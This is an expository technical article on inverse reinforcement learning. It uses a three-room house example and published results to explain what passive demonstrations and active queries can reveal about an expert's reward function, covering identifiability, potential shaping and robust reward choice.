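# Passive demonstrations, active queries, and what a learner can identify about an expert's reward

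## Rewards, experts, and the ways a learner can gather evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an expert wants, expressed as a reward function, from the way the expert acts. The expert may be a person, an animal or a piece of software, and the reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, and there are typically a great many.

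A passive learner cannot choose its evidence. It receives recordings of the expert, and more recordings of the same kind tend not to rule out any more candidate rewards. An active learner can query the expert. It might ask what the expert would do in a particular state, request a demonstration (a record of the expert acting) in an altered environment, or ask which of two outcomes the expert prefers. Research on active IRL is largely about whether such queries resolve the ambiguity that recordings leave, and how much effort they require.

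### Three rooms

Suppose an expert lives in a house with three rooms, A, B and C. At every step the expert can stay put or move to either of the other rooms. The expert receives a reward of 1 for each step spent in A, 0.4 for each step in B and 0 for each step in C. The learner knows the floor plan but not the rewards.

An environment is a triple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \tau)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of actions, and the dynamics $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the house, the states are the rooms, each action is a choice of the next room, and every transition probability is 0 or 1. Adding a reward function and a discount to the environment gives a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

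The expert's life in the house has no last step, so the rewards need discounting if their sum is to stay finite. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, a payment of 1 counts for 0.9 one step ahead and for about 0.35 ten steps ahead. The return of a path through the environment is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

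An expert who stays in A forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Staying in B forever gives 4.

The value of a state is the return to expect from there onwards under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,G \mid s_0 = s, \pi\,]$$

The Q-value also fixes the first action, and lets the policy take over afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau}[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,]$$

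The best policy in the house is to go to A and stay there. Its values, marked with a star, are $V^*(A) = 10$, $V^*(B) = 0.4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.4$ and $V^*(C) = 9$. For an expert in B, the Q-value is 9.4 for moving to A, 8.86 for staying one more step, and 8.5 for moving to C. The gaps are small because the expert can correct any mistake one step later.

The reward in the house depends only on the room. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also make the reward depend only on the state, partly to avoid overfitting. The formulas above follow the more general version in Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward may depend on the whole transition. The choice matters because a reward function with more freedom to vary is harder to identify.

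### Why look for the reward at all

A learner that only has to behave like the expert may not need to know the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

The main argument for learning the reward rather than copying the expert's policy is that the environment may change. Suppose someone locks the door between A and B. A policy copied from an expert who always used that door still contains the rule "from B, go to A", which is now useless, and doesn't specify an alternative. A learner that knows the rewards can replan. It can compare going round through C, worth 8.5, with staying in B, worth 4, and choose to go round. Using a reward learned in one environment to choose actions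 in another is called transfer, and Ramachandran and Amir recommend IRL over copying for this reason.

Experts also make mistakes, and a learner that copies them repeats those mistakes. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner with enough knowledge of the reward can outperform the expert who taught it. In other cases, researchers want to know the reward itself, as when they study what motivates mice in a maze. Once a learner knows that one action is better than another in some state, asking how much better won't improve its behavior, but someone who wants to know the reward might still ask.

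A learned reward does not always transfer to new environments, however. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained several methods on randomly generated environments with 20 states and tested them on 1,000 unseen ones. A reward learned from 100 demonstrations in a single environment had a worst-case loss of about 0.18, compared with about 0.15 for a policy that simply copied the expert. When the learner could choose among ten diverse environments for its demonstrations, the learned reward's loss fell to about 0.03. A learned reward is better than a copied policy only if the evidence determines the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment.

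### Three models of an expert

To infer an expert's reward from behaviour, a learner has to assume something about how the expert chooses actions given that reward. Most IRL algorithms make one of three assumptions, which Skalse and Abate treat as the standard models.

The simplest expert is the optimal one, who takes only actions with the highest Q-value. In the house, this expert heads for A from every room. Observing the expert once in each room is enough to learn what the expert does, but not whether A is slightly or much better than B.

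A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes, and makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The probability of each action is exponential in its Q-value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliable the expert is. At zero the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach the optimal ones. With $\beta = 1$, the expert in room B moves to A about 50% of the time, stays 29% of the time and goes to C 20% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, those figures become 93%, 6% and 1%. The frequencies depend on the gaps between Q-values, so this expert's errors are evidence of how much worse the alternatives are. Ramachandran and Amir built their method on a similar model, in which the coefficient represents confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The learner usually has to know $\beta$ in advance, and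 Bajgar and colleagues assume that it does.

The third model is the maximum-entropy expert (in full, maximum causal entropy). This expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices spread out:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t)) \big)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the choice probabilities, a measure of how random they are, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. Skalse and Abate defend the bonus with the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who knows that they sometimes miss connections may sensibly prefer the direct train. A preference for plans that still work under some randomness roughly captures this. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,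 called IRL with this model the most popular formulation at the time.

The two noisy models differ in how they treat the future. A Boltzmann-rational expert rates each action as if all its later choices will be optimal, while a maximum-entropy expert accounts for randomness in those choices. In the three-room house, they produce identical behaviour when $\alpha = 1/\beta$ because every room opens onto the same choices. Locking a door makes their behaviour differ. Real people fit none of the three models exactly, which is a serious problem for some inferences.

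### Identifiability and sample efficiency

Weighing two suitcases together a thousand times gives a very precise total but doesn't show how much each one weighs. Evidence about rewards can fail in the same way, and this failure is different from the more common one of not having enough data.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes the distinction exact by treating a source of evidence as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns data. With unlimited data, the learner knows $f(R^*)$ perfectly, where $R^*$ is the expert's true reward. If another reward $R'$ has $f(R') = f(R^*)$, no amount of that evidence will rule it out. The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the evidence so far, and identifiability concerns which of them remain as the data grows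 without limit.

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour, so it would be too strict to require that evidence leave only one function. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions on states have the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. Rewards of 2, 1.4 and 1 in the three rooms would therefore lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. The scale of the reward matters in their setting because tasks can add known rewards to the expert's own. Without these additions, doubling all the rewards would also leave an optimal expert's behaviour unchanged. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if unlimited evidence of that kind determines it apart from such harmless differences.

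A learner may need less evidence if it will use the reward for only one purpose. Skalse and colleagues represent that use as a second function $g$, such as one that returns an optimal policy for a given environment. The evidence is sufficient if every reward that matches the data gives the same value of $g$. The remaining ambiguity can therefore be harmless while the learner stays in the same, unchanged house, but it can cause serious failures if the learner has to move to another.

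Sample efficiency is about how fast a learner approaches the limit, wherever the limit lies. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples it takes to estimate the feasible reward set itself. In the worst case any method needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

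samples, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Halving the error takes four times the data. All that data buys a sharper outline of the set, which may still be enormous.

Both quantities appear in a result of Villin and colleagues, who bound the loss from using a learned reward in a new environment by a sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so further demonstrations don't reduce it. Choosing well among the available environments reduces only the first term. On sets of 100 random mazes, a learner that always picked the maze it could still learn the most from needed 20 demonstrations to match what a learner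 cycling through the mazes reached with 100. Both learners were approaching the same limit, however, because they had the same mazes available.

### Kind of evidence, variety of situations, and adaptive choice

An active method can do better than a passive one for three reasons, which are easy to confuse.

An expert can supply evidence as behaviour, such as single actions or whole demonstrations, or as judgements, such as a statement that one outcome is better than another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat both as constraints on the reward. If the expert is optimal, a demonstrated policy leaves only the rewards under which no other policy earns more. A judgement that path 2 is at least as good as path 1 leaves only the rewards with $G(\text{path 1}) \le G(\text{path 2})$. The feasible set contains the rewards that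 satisfy every constraint, so new feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it.

Another is the variety of situations the evidence comes from, meaning how many starting states, environments, and different pairs of outcomes it covers. Variety does not require an active learner. Amin and colleagues contrast a learner that chooses its own tasks with one that is given tasks chosen by "nature", and those tasks may also vary widely.

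The last is whether the queries are adaptive, meaning that the learner chooses each one based on earlier answers. A learner can be active without being adaptive. For example, Villin and colleagues describe a version of their method that selects all the environments before the first demonstration, for cases where going back and forth with the expert is impractical.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Variety of situations | Adaptive |
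|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed video archive | Behaviour | One environment, and only the states the expert happened to visit | No |
| Demonstrations from many given environments | Behaviour | Wide, but outside the learner's control | No |
| Fixed set of comparisons | Judgements | As wide as the pairs on the list | No |
| Adaptive questioner | Either | Whatever the learner may ask about | Yes |

The learner in Bajgar and colleagues' work chooses its queries adaptively, but only within one environment, a grid with patches of mud, water and lava and unknown rewards. It keeps a probability distribution over those rewards and computes, for every possible starting square, the information gain of a demonstration from there, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty. It then requests a demonstration from the square with the highest information gain, updates the distribution and repeats. The dynamics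 stay the same throughout. A passive learner that receives demonstrations from many environments may well learn more about the reward, even though it cannot choose them.

Suppose a passive learner receives unlimited answers to every query on a fixed list. An adaptive learner limited to the same list cannot end up with a smaller feasible set of rewards, because the passive learner already has every constraint it could obtain. It can only reach the same feasible set with fewer queries. To learn more in the limit, it has to ask for something outside the list, such as a judgement when the recorded data contain only actions, or a demonstration in a house with different doors.

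## What watching an expert in one environment leaves undetermined

Suppose a learner has watched the expert in the three-room house long enough to know the expert's whole policy, which is to go to A and stay there. The true rewards for A, B and C are (1, 0.4, 0). An expert with rewards (1, 0, 0.9) would behave the same way. So might an expert with rewards (0, 0, 0), who has no reason to prefer any room but happens to go to A.

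### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that fit an observed policy. For rewards that depend only on the state, written as a vector $R$, the policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

in every state and for every action $a$. The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy. $P_a$ holds the same probabilities for an expert who takes action $a$ everywhere.

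The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ equals $R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$, which is the value of each state under the observed policy. Multiplying it by $P_\pi$ gives the expected value of the next state if the expert follows the policy, and multiplying it by $P_a$ gives the expected value if the expert departs from the policy for one step. The reward for the current state is the same either way, so it drops out. The condition holds when no single departure raises the expected value of the next state. In that case no sequence of departures helps either, so checking one step is enough.

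In the house, the observed policy gives these values:

$$V(A) = 10R(A), \qquad V(B) = R(B) + 9R(A), \qquad V(C) = R(C) + 9R(A)$$

Going to A is optimal if $V(A)$ is at least as large as the other two values, which simplifies to $R(A) \ge R(B)$ and $R(A) \ge R(C)$. These two inequalities are all we can learn from an optimal expert's policy here. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, they rule out two thirds of the possible combinations, and more video of the expert would not rule out any others.

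A reward that is equal in all states, such as the zero reward, always passes because it makes the left-hand side zero for any environment and policy. Every policy is optimal under such a reward. A learner could require a strict inequality to exclude these rewards, but (0.001, 0, 0) would still pass.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested a rule for picking one reward from the many that fit. The rule maximizes the margin by which the expert's action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) still uses this rule. If the rewards in the house must lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is small, the rule picks (1, 0, 0). This is a reasonable guess, but it misses that the expert likes B.

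The guess can also be poor in larger environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an expert on a 10 by 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They gave the learner the expert's full policy in a single maze and applied Ng and Russell's rule, repeating this with 100 random mazes and ten penalty strengths. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the learned reward was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

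If the reward may also depend on the action, even more rewards fit. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an explicit formula for all of them in episodes of fixed length. With discounting instead, the formula becomes

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - A(s,a)$$

where $A(s,a)$ is zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. One can make up any value $V$ for each state and any penalty $A$ for each action not taken, and the result will fit the expert's behaviour. In the house there are nine rewards to find, one for each action in each room. The formula has three free values and six free penalties, so the expert's policy doesn't fix a single one of the nine.

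### Potential shaping

The made-up values in that formula are an instance of potential shaping. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for each transition to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose B has a potential of 5 and the other rooms have none. Entering B from A or C now earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving B for A or C costs 5. Staying in B for a step does both at once, for a net cost of 0.5. The new rewards look nothing like the old ones:

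| From | Original reward | To A, after shaping | To B, after shaping | To C, after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | −4.6 | −0.1 | −4.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Shaping adds nothing to the total discounted reward of a detour from C to B and back, even though the shaped rewards make it look as if the expert loves going into B. The step into B adds 4.5. The step back subtracts 5, but it comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the gain.

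On any path of $n$ steps, nearly all the added terms cancel, and the return changes by $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the path never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every plan that starts in B is therefore worth 5 less than before, and every plan that starts in A or C is worth the same. The ranking of plans from any given room doesn't change, so the best plan stays the same.

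The penalty for leaving B is essential. Without it, an expert that received 4.5 on each entry into B would get about 31 by shuttling between A and B, compared with 10 for staying in A. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the additions must sum to zero around any loop so that cycles are not rewarded.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number both preserve the optimal policies. They also proved, as a partial converse, that any other change may make a different policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. A learner that has watched an expert in one known environment does know more, and many other changes also preserve the optimal policy there. For example, no potential turns (1, 0.4, 0) into (1, 0, 0.9), but the two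 rewards produce the same behaviour in this house.

The form of the reward determines how much shaping is possible. Ng, Harada and Russell define rewards on transitions. If the reward can depend only on the current room, the shaped rewards in the table are not allowed, because they also vary with the destination. In this house, only potentials that are equal in every room still work. For instance, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to the reward for every step. If the reward can depend on the room and the action, any potential works again, because with reliable doors the room and action determine the destination.

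### Ambiguity that another environment could expose

The rewards (2, 1.4, 1) and (1, 0, 0.9) both fit what the learner has seen. The first is harmless because it is the true reward with 1 added in every room, but the second could mislead the learner. Amin and Singh distinguish the two cases by calling state rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. They treat equivalent rewards as expressing the same preferences on different scales. They call the ambiguity between equivalent rewards representational unidentifiability and remove it by convention, rescaling each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

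Experimental unidentifiability occurs when rewards that are not equivalent fit the same observations. For example, an expert whose rewards for A, B and C are (1, 0.4, 0) and an expert whose rewards are (1, 0, 0.9) both settle in A while it is open. If someone locks A with the expert outside, the first expert settles in B and the second in C.

Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which the expert takes the shortest path to a square x from any starting point. The learner cannot tell whether x is the only square worth anything, or whether another square, y, is also worth something, but less than x, so that the expert passes through y only when it lies on a shortest path to x. In a second maze, with the walls in different places, the expert's route shows that y does have value. In a third, x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and the expert goes to y. This gives the learner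 a lower bound on y's value relative to x's, which they could not get from the first maze however long they watched. If the discount is 0.9, the other squares are worth nothing and the two distances are exactly 11 and 4, then y must be worth at least $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

Observing the expert in more environments can never rule out the zero reward, even when it is not equivalent to the expert's true reward, because every policy is optimal under it in every environment. Amin and Singh count this ambiguity as representational. They require the learner to find the true reward, up to units, only when that reward is not constant. If it is constant, the learner may give any answer. They argue that no learner could do better, since an expert who doesn't care what happens could behave exactly like one who does.

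Researchers still use conventions of this kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers only non-negative rewards that sum to 1 over all states and actions. This fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward, but it still allows a reward that is equal for every state and action. Setting the units in this way doesn't determine whether the expert prefers B to C.

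### What policies and recordings determine

A noisy expert reveals more about its reward than an optimal one. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much more by listing, for each type of expert, every change to the reward that would leave the observed behavior the same. Their main theorems define rewards on transitions.

For an optimal expert, they assume that the learner sees the policy in every state and that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. An action that the expert never takes must then be worse, which excludes the zero reward. The policy determines which actions are optimal in each state and nothing else. Another reward $R'$ fits if there is some function $\Psi$ on the states for which

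$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau}[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is one of the expert's optimal actions. The function $\Psi$ turns out to be the optimal value function for $R'$. As before, one can make up the values and then find rewards to match. Without the assumption that the expert uses every optimal action, the zero reward is possible again.

With a Boltzmann-rational expert, the learner can calculate the gaps between Q-values from the frequency of mistakes. In each state, the logarithm of the ratio between two choices' probabilities equals $\beta$ times the gap between their Q-values. With $\beta = 5$, the expert in the house chooses A about 14.9 times as often as B. The logarithm of 14.9 is 2.7, and dividing by 5 gives a gap of 0.54. If the reward depends only on the room, dividing by the discount of 0.9 gives 0.6, which is how much more A is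 worth than B. The alternative (1, 0, 0.9) no longer fits, because an expert with that reward would go to C 39% of the time instead of 1%. The zero reward doesn't fit either, because it would make all three choices equally common.

With rewards on transitions, two kinds of change to the reward remain possible. One is potential shaping, which shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount and so leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The shaped rewards in the table above would therefore produce the same mistakes at the same rates. The other is S′-redistribution, a term from Skalse and colleagues. When an action can have several outcomes, the expert cares only about the average reward, so the reward for one outcome can rise if the reward for another falls enough to keep the average the same. The reward for an outcome that never happens can be anything.

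The proof that nothing else is possible works backwards from the policy. The choice probabilities fix how much worse each action is than the best one. If two rewards agree on all these differences, their Q-values can differ only by a constant in each state, and a potential function accounts for that constant. Once the Q-values also agree, the equation that defines them fixes the average reward for each action in each state. The same theorem holds for the maximum-entropy expert, again with a known $\beta$.

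All of this assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy in every state, but recordings show only the states the expert visits. This makes little difference for the two noisy experts, who eventually try every action and so visit every state they can reach. An optimal expert who starts in C, however, goes to A and never visits B.

If rewards can depend on transitions, the recordings leave much about B undetermined. The expert might dislike the door from B to A so much that they would go round through C to avoid it, and no recording that starts in C would show this. B might even be worth 100 per step. Staying there would then be worth 1,000, or 900 from one step away, so the expert would go in unless the penalty for entering were nearly as large. A penalty of 900 is enough to keep the expert out, and the recordings would look the same as before. Skalse and colleagues note that rewards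 in unvisited states can vary freely only as long as the rewards for transitions into them compensate.

*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers a learner that keeps only the rewards that would fit whatever the expert does in states the learner hasn't seen. Such a reward must make every action equally good in all of those states. Because this is so restrictive, the paper concludes that the usual feasible set, which requires knowing the expert's action everywhere, is not a useful target for learning from recordings.

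| Unlimited evidence | Changes to a transition reward that the evidence cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal expert's policy in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Recordings of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the visited states |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy expert | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
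| Recordings of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy expert | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and any change to unreachable transitions |

Skalse and colleagues also consider rewards that depend only on states, or only on states and actions. S′-redistribution then disappears, because there is no longer a separate reward for each outcome. Some potential shaping usually remains, and how much depends on the layout of the environment.

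### Acting in the same environment or in another

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner only has to act well in the house it has watched. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited recordings of any of the three experts are enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment and starting states. A learner that settles on (1, 0, 0.9) is wrong about B and C, but it still goes to A.

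This reassurance does not cover a learner that picks the zero reward, because that learner could do anything. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the ranking of the other policies also matters, because practical reinforcement learning algorithms may not find the best one. Under (1, 0, 0.9), staying in C is worth 9 out of a possible 10. An algorithm that accepted this as good enough would earn nothing under the expert's true reward.

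The ambiguity can be much worse when the environment changes. In Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, a learner watches the expert under dynamics $\tau_1$ and then has to act under dynamics $\tau_2$. For any function $L(s,a)$, there is a reward that fits the observations perfectly under $\tau_1$ and whose average under $\tau_2$ equals $L(s,a)$ wherever the two dynamics differ. The observations therefore don't constrain what the learner will think its actions are worth in those places.

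Suppose the door from B to A becomes faulty and one time in ten sends whoever uses it to C instead. While the door worked, nobody going from B to A ended up in C, so the learned reward for that event could be anything. Suppose it is −1,003.6, and the reward for reaching A is 0.4. The average reward for trying the door is now 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1,003.6 = −100, and the learner will give up a lot of other reward to avoid it. If the learned reward were 996.4 instead, the average would be +100 and the learner would try the door as often as it could. Similarly, in the general proof, the old and new dynamics each give one linear equation for the rewards of the possible outcomes, and both equations can hold at once because the two sets of probabilities differ.

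The theorem applies to evidence from all three experts, since their policies all derive from Q-values. It also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action, and it fails for rewards on states or state-action pairs. Skalse and colleagues warn that choosing one of these narrower forms assumes that the expert doesn't care about outcomes beyond the state and action. That assumption may be false, even if few designers would allow a reward for something that never happens.

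Restricting the reward to a narrower form doesn't always solve the problem either. The rewards (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both depend only on the room. If the first is the true reward and the learner has picked the second, it goes to C when someone locks A and earns nothing, while staying in B would have been worth 4. In this house, the learner could avoid the mistake if it knew both that the reward depends only on the room and that the expert's errors follow the Boltzmann model. If the expert were optimal, its demonstrations wouldn't show the learner that it had picked the wrong reward.

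### Single environments that identify the reward

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) found that an expert's behaviour in a single environment is sometimes enough to determine the reward for every state-action pair, up to one constant added to all of them. They studied a maximum-entropy expert whose reward depends on the state and the action, and whose task ends after a known number of steps.

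The argument has two stages. If each action's outcome is deterministic and the expert always starts in the same place, the probability of each path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The learner can therefore infer each path's total reward, up to a constant, from how often the expert takes it. The learner then has to divide each total among the individual steps. This is like working out the price of each item from receipts that list the items but give only the total price, which requires enough different combinations of items.

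Kim and colleagues expressed this requirement as a property of the environment's layout. If the expert can get from any state-action pair to any other, the reward is identifiable, given enough steps, exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. A single place where the expert can stay put satisfies this condition, because it is a loop of length 1. The three-room house therefore satisfies it, and five moves are enough to identify the reward there. The reward is not identifiable in a long row of rooms where the expert has to move at every step. The expert would alternate between odd and even rooms, so adding 1 to the reward in all the odd rooms would add the same amount to every path from a given start.

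This seems to contradict Skalse and colleagues, who found that potential shaping always remains possible for a maximum-entropy expert, but their expert never stops. Over a finite number of steps, the term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ doesn't vanish, so the last move reveals the shaping. An expert with the original rewards has no preference on the last move, because it will collect no reward from the room it enters. An expert with the shaped rewards can collect 4.5 by stepping into B, so it usually does.

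The paper suggests that neuroscientists who want to infer what motivates a mouse in a maze should design the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is. This advice is useful if the mouse behaves like a maximum-entropy planner with a known deadline and the maze has no chance events.

Randomness in the environment can make the result fail completely. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment where every action leads to a random state, with all states equally likely. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but the expert can do nothing to make reaching it more likely, so it chooses actions at random, as it would if all states had the same reward. They left open which environments with randomness, if any, let a learner identify the reward.

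### Choosing a reward when many remain

A learner that can't gather more evidence still has to do something. Most methods pick one reward from the feasible set, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing whatever does best in the worst case. If $x$ is the thing to be chosen and $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$ is the loss it would cause if the true reward were $r$, the robust choice is

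$$\arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set.

Suppose A is locked in the house, and the learner must choose either B or C to live in for good. It knows only that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that A's is the highest. Whichever it chooses, it could lose as much as 10, because the other might be worth 1 per step and the chosen one nothing. If it tosses a fair coin to decide, its expected loss is at most 5. Under the expert's true reward, however, the coin toss earns only 2 on average, half of what B would give.

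The choice $x$ can be an estimate instead of a policy. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person called Alice likes or dislikes three kinds of object on a road. The learner uses six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons, to estimate how strongly she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. Across the rewards that fit this feedback, the strength of her preference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Because the range includes negative numbers, the learner can't even tell which policy she prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

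Lazzati and Metelli use the worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a given purpose. If the loss is too high, the learner should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. When $x$ is itself a reward, the robust choice is a kind of centre of the feasible set. This centre can lie outside the set, in which case the safest reward to use is one the learner knows is not the expert's.

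Planning for the worst case can be overly cautious, because it gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a likely one. Lazzati and Metelli use it because they assume no probabilities over the feasible rewards. A learner that does assume probabilities can plan with the average reward instead. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest average return over the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), also by Lazzati and Metelli, derives formulas for such averages. In the house, if all the feasible rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average is (0.75, 0.375, 0.375). With A locked, B and C have the same average reward, so the learner still has to guess between them.

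## Asking what the expert would do in a chosen state

A recording of an optimal expert who starts in C never shows what the expert would do in B. The simplest remedy is a state query, in which the learner picks a state without changing the environment. The expert then either names the action they would take there or gives a demonstration that starts there.

A single query can rule out many rewards. The recordings from C left open the possibility that B is worth 100 per step and that only a large penalty for entering keeps the expert out. An expert with that reward would stay if placed in B. The expert in our example goes to A instead, so the learner can discard that reward.

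But state queries can at most reveal what the expert does in every state. That is the expert's policy, and many different rewards fit the same policy.

### Three questions in the three-room house

Suppose the learner knows that the reward depends only on the room, considers all rewards between 0 and 1 equally likely, and is asking an optimal expert. Each room has a one in three chance of being the best, so the first answer provides $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, of information. The expert says they would go to A. Since every room offers the same choices, the learner can now predict the answers in the other two rooms, and asking there provides no new information. All three answers together show only that A is at least as good as B and C, which the learner already knew from the recorded policy. The learner still can't tell how B compares with C.

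A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 5$ reveals more, because they go to B by mistake 6% of the time and to C only 1% of the time. Only these mistakes, about one answer in 14, help the learner tell which of B and C has the higher reward. It takes about 32 answers on average before the evidence favours the true rewards by 20 to 1 over the same rewards with B and C swapped. The learner can't speed this up by choosing where to ask, since the expert makes the same mistakes at the same rates in every room. In less symmetrical environments the choice of state matters, and researchers have proposed several rules for choosing one.

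### Asking where the expert's action is uncertain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active IRL in 2009. As Bajgar and colleagues describe the method, the learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards, each of which implies certain action probabilities in each state. The learner asks what the expert would do in the state where it is most uncertain about these probabilities, as measured by their entropy.

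This rule can pick a state where the learner already knows what to do. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second is worth 1. The first action is better either way, but the two possibilities give an entropy of 1 bit. In the other state, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The learner doesn't know which action is better, but there is an 82% chance that they are equal, so the entropy is only 0.86 bits. The rule chooses the first state, where an answer can't improve the learner's policy.

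The example is less of a problem in practice, because the method sorts probabilities into buckets before computing the entropy. With $\beta = 2$, the value Bajgar and colleagues use, the expert takes the better action more than 99.9% of the time whether it is worth 5 or 7. With ten buckets of equal width, both probabilities would fall into the same bucket, so the rule would choose the other state. The problem returns if the expert is much noisier. With $\beta = 0.2$, the two probabilities are 69% and 77%, which fall into different buckets.

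In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park used a simpler measure, the unpredictability of the expert's actions, to choose starting states for whole demonstrations. This can fail completely, as it did in one of Bajgar and colleagues' grids, which has a "jail" square that no action can leave. All actions there are equally useless, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks one at random, and more demonstrations don't make the choice any easier to predict. Under this rule, the learner requested every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing useful. A better rule has to ignore the expert's own randomness and select states where an answer would reduce the learner's ignorance.

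### Narrowing down a list of candidates

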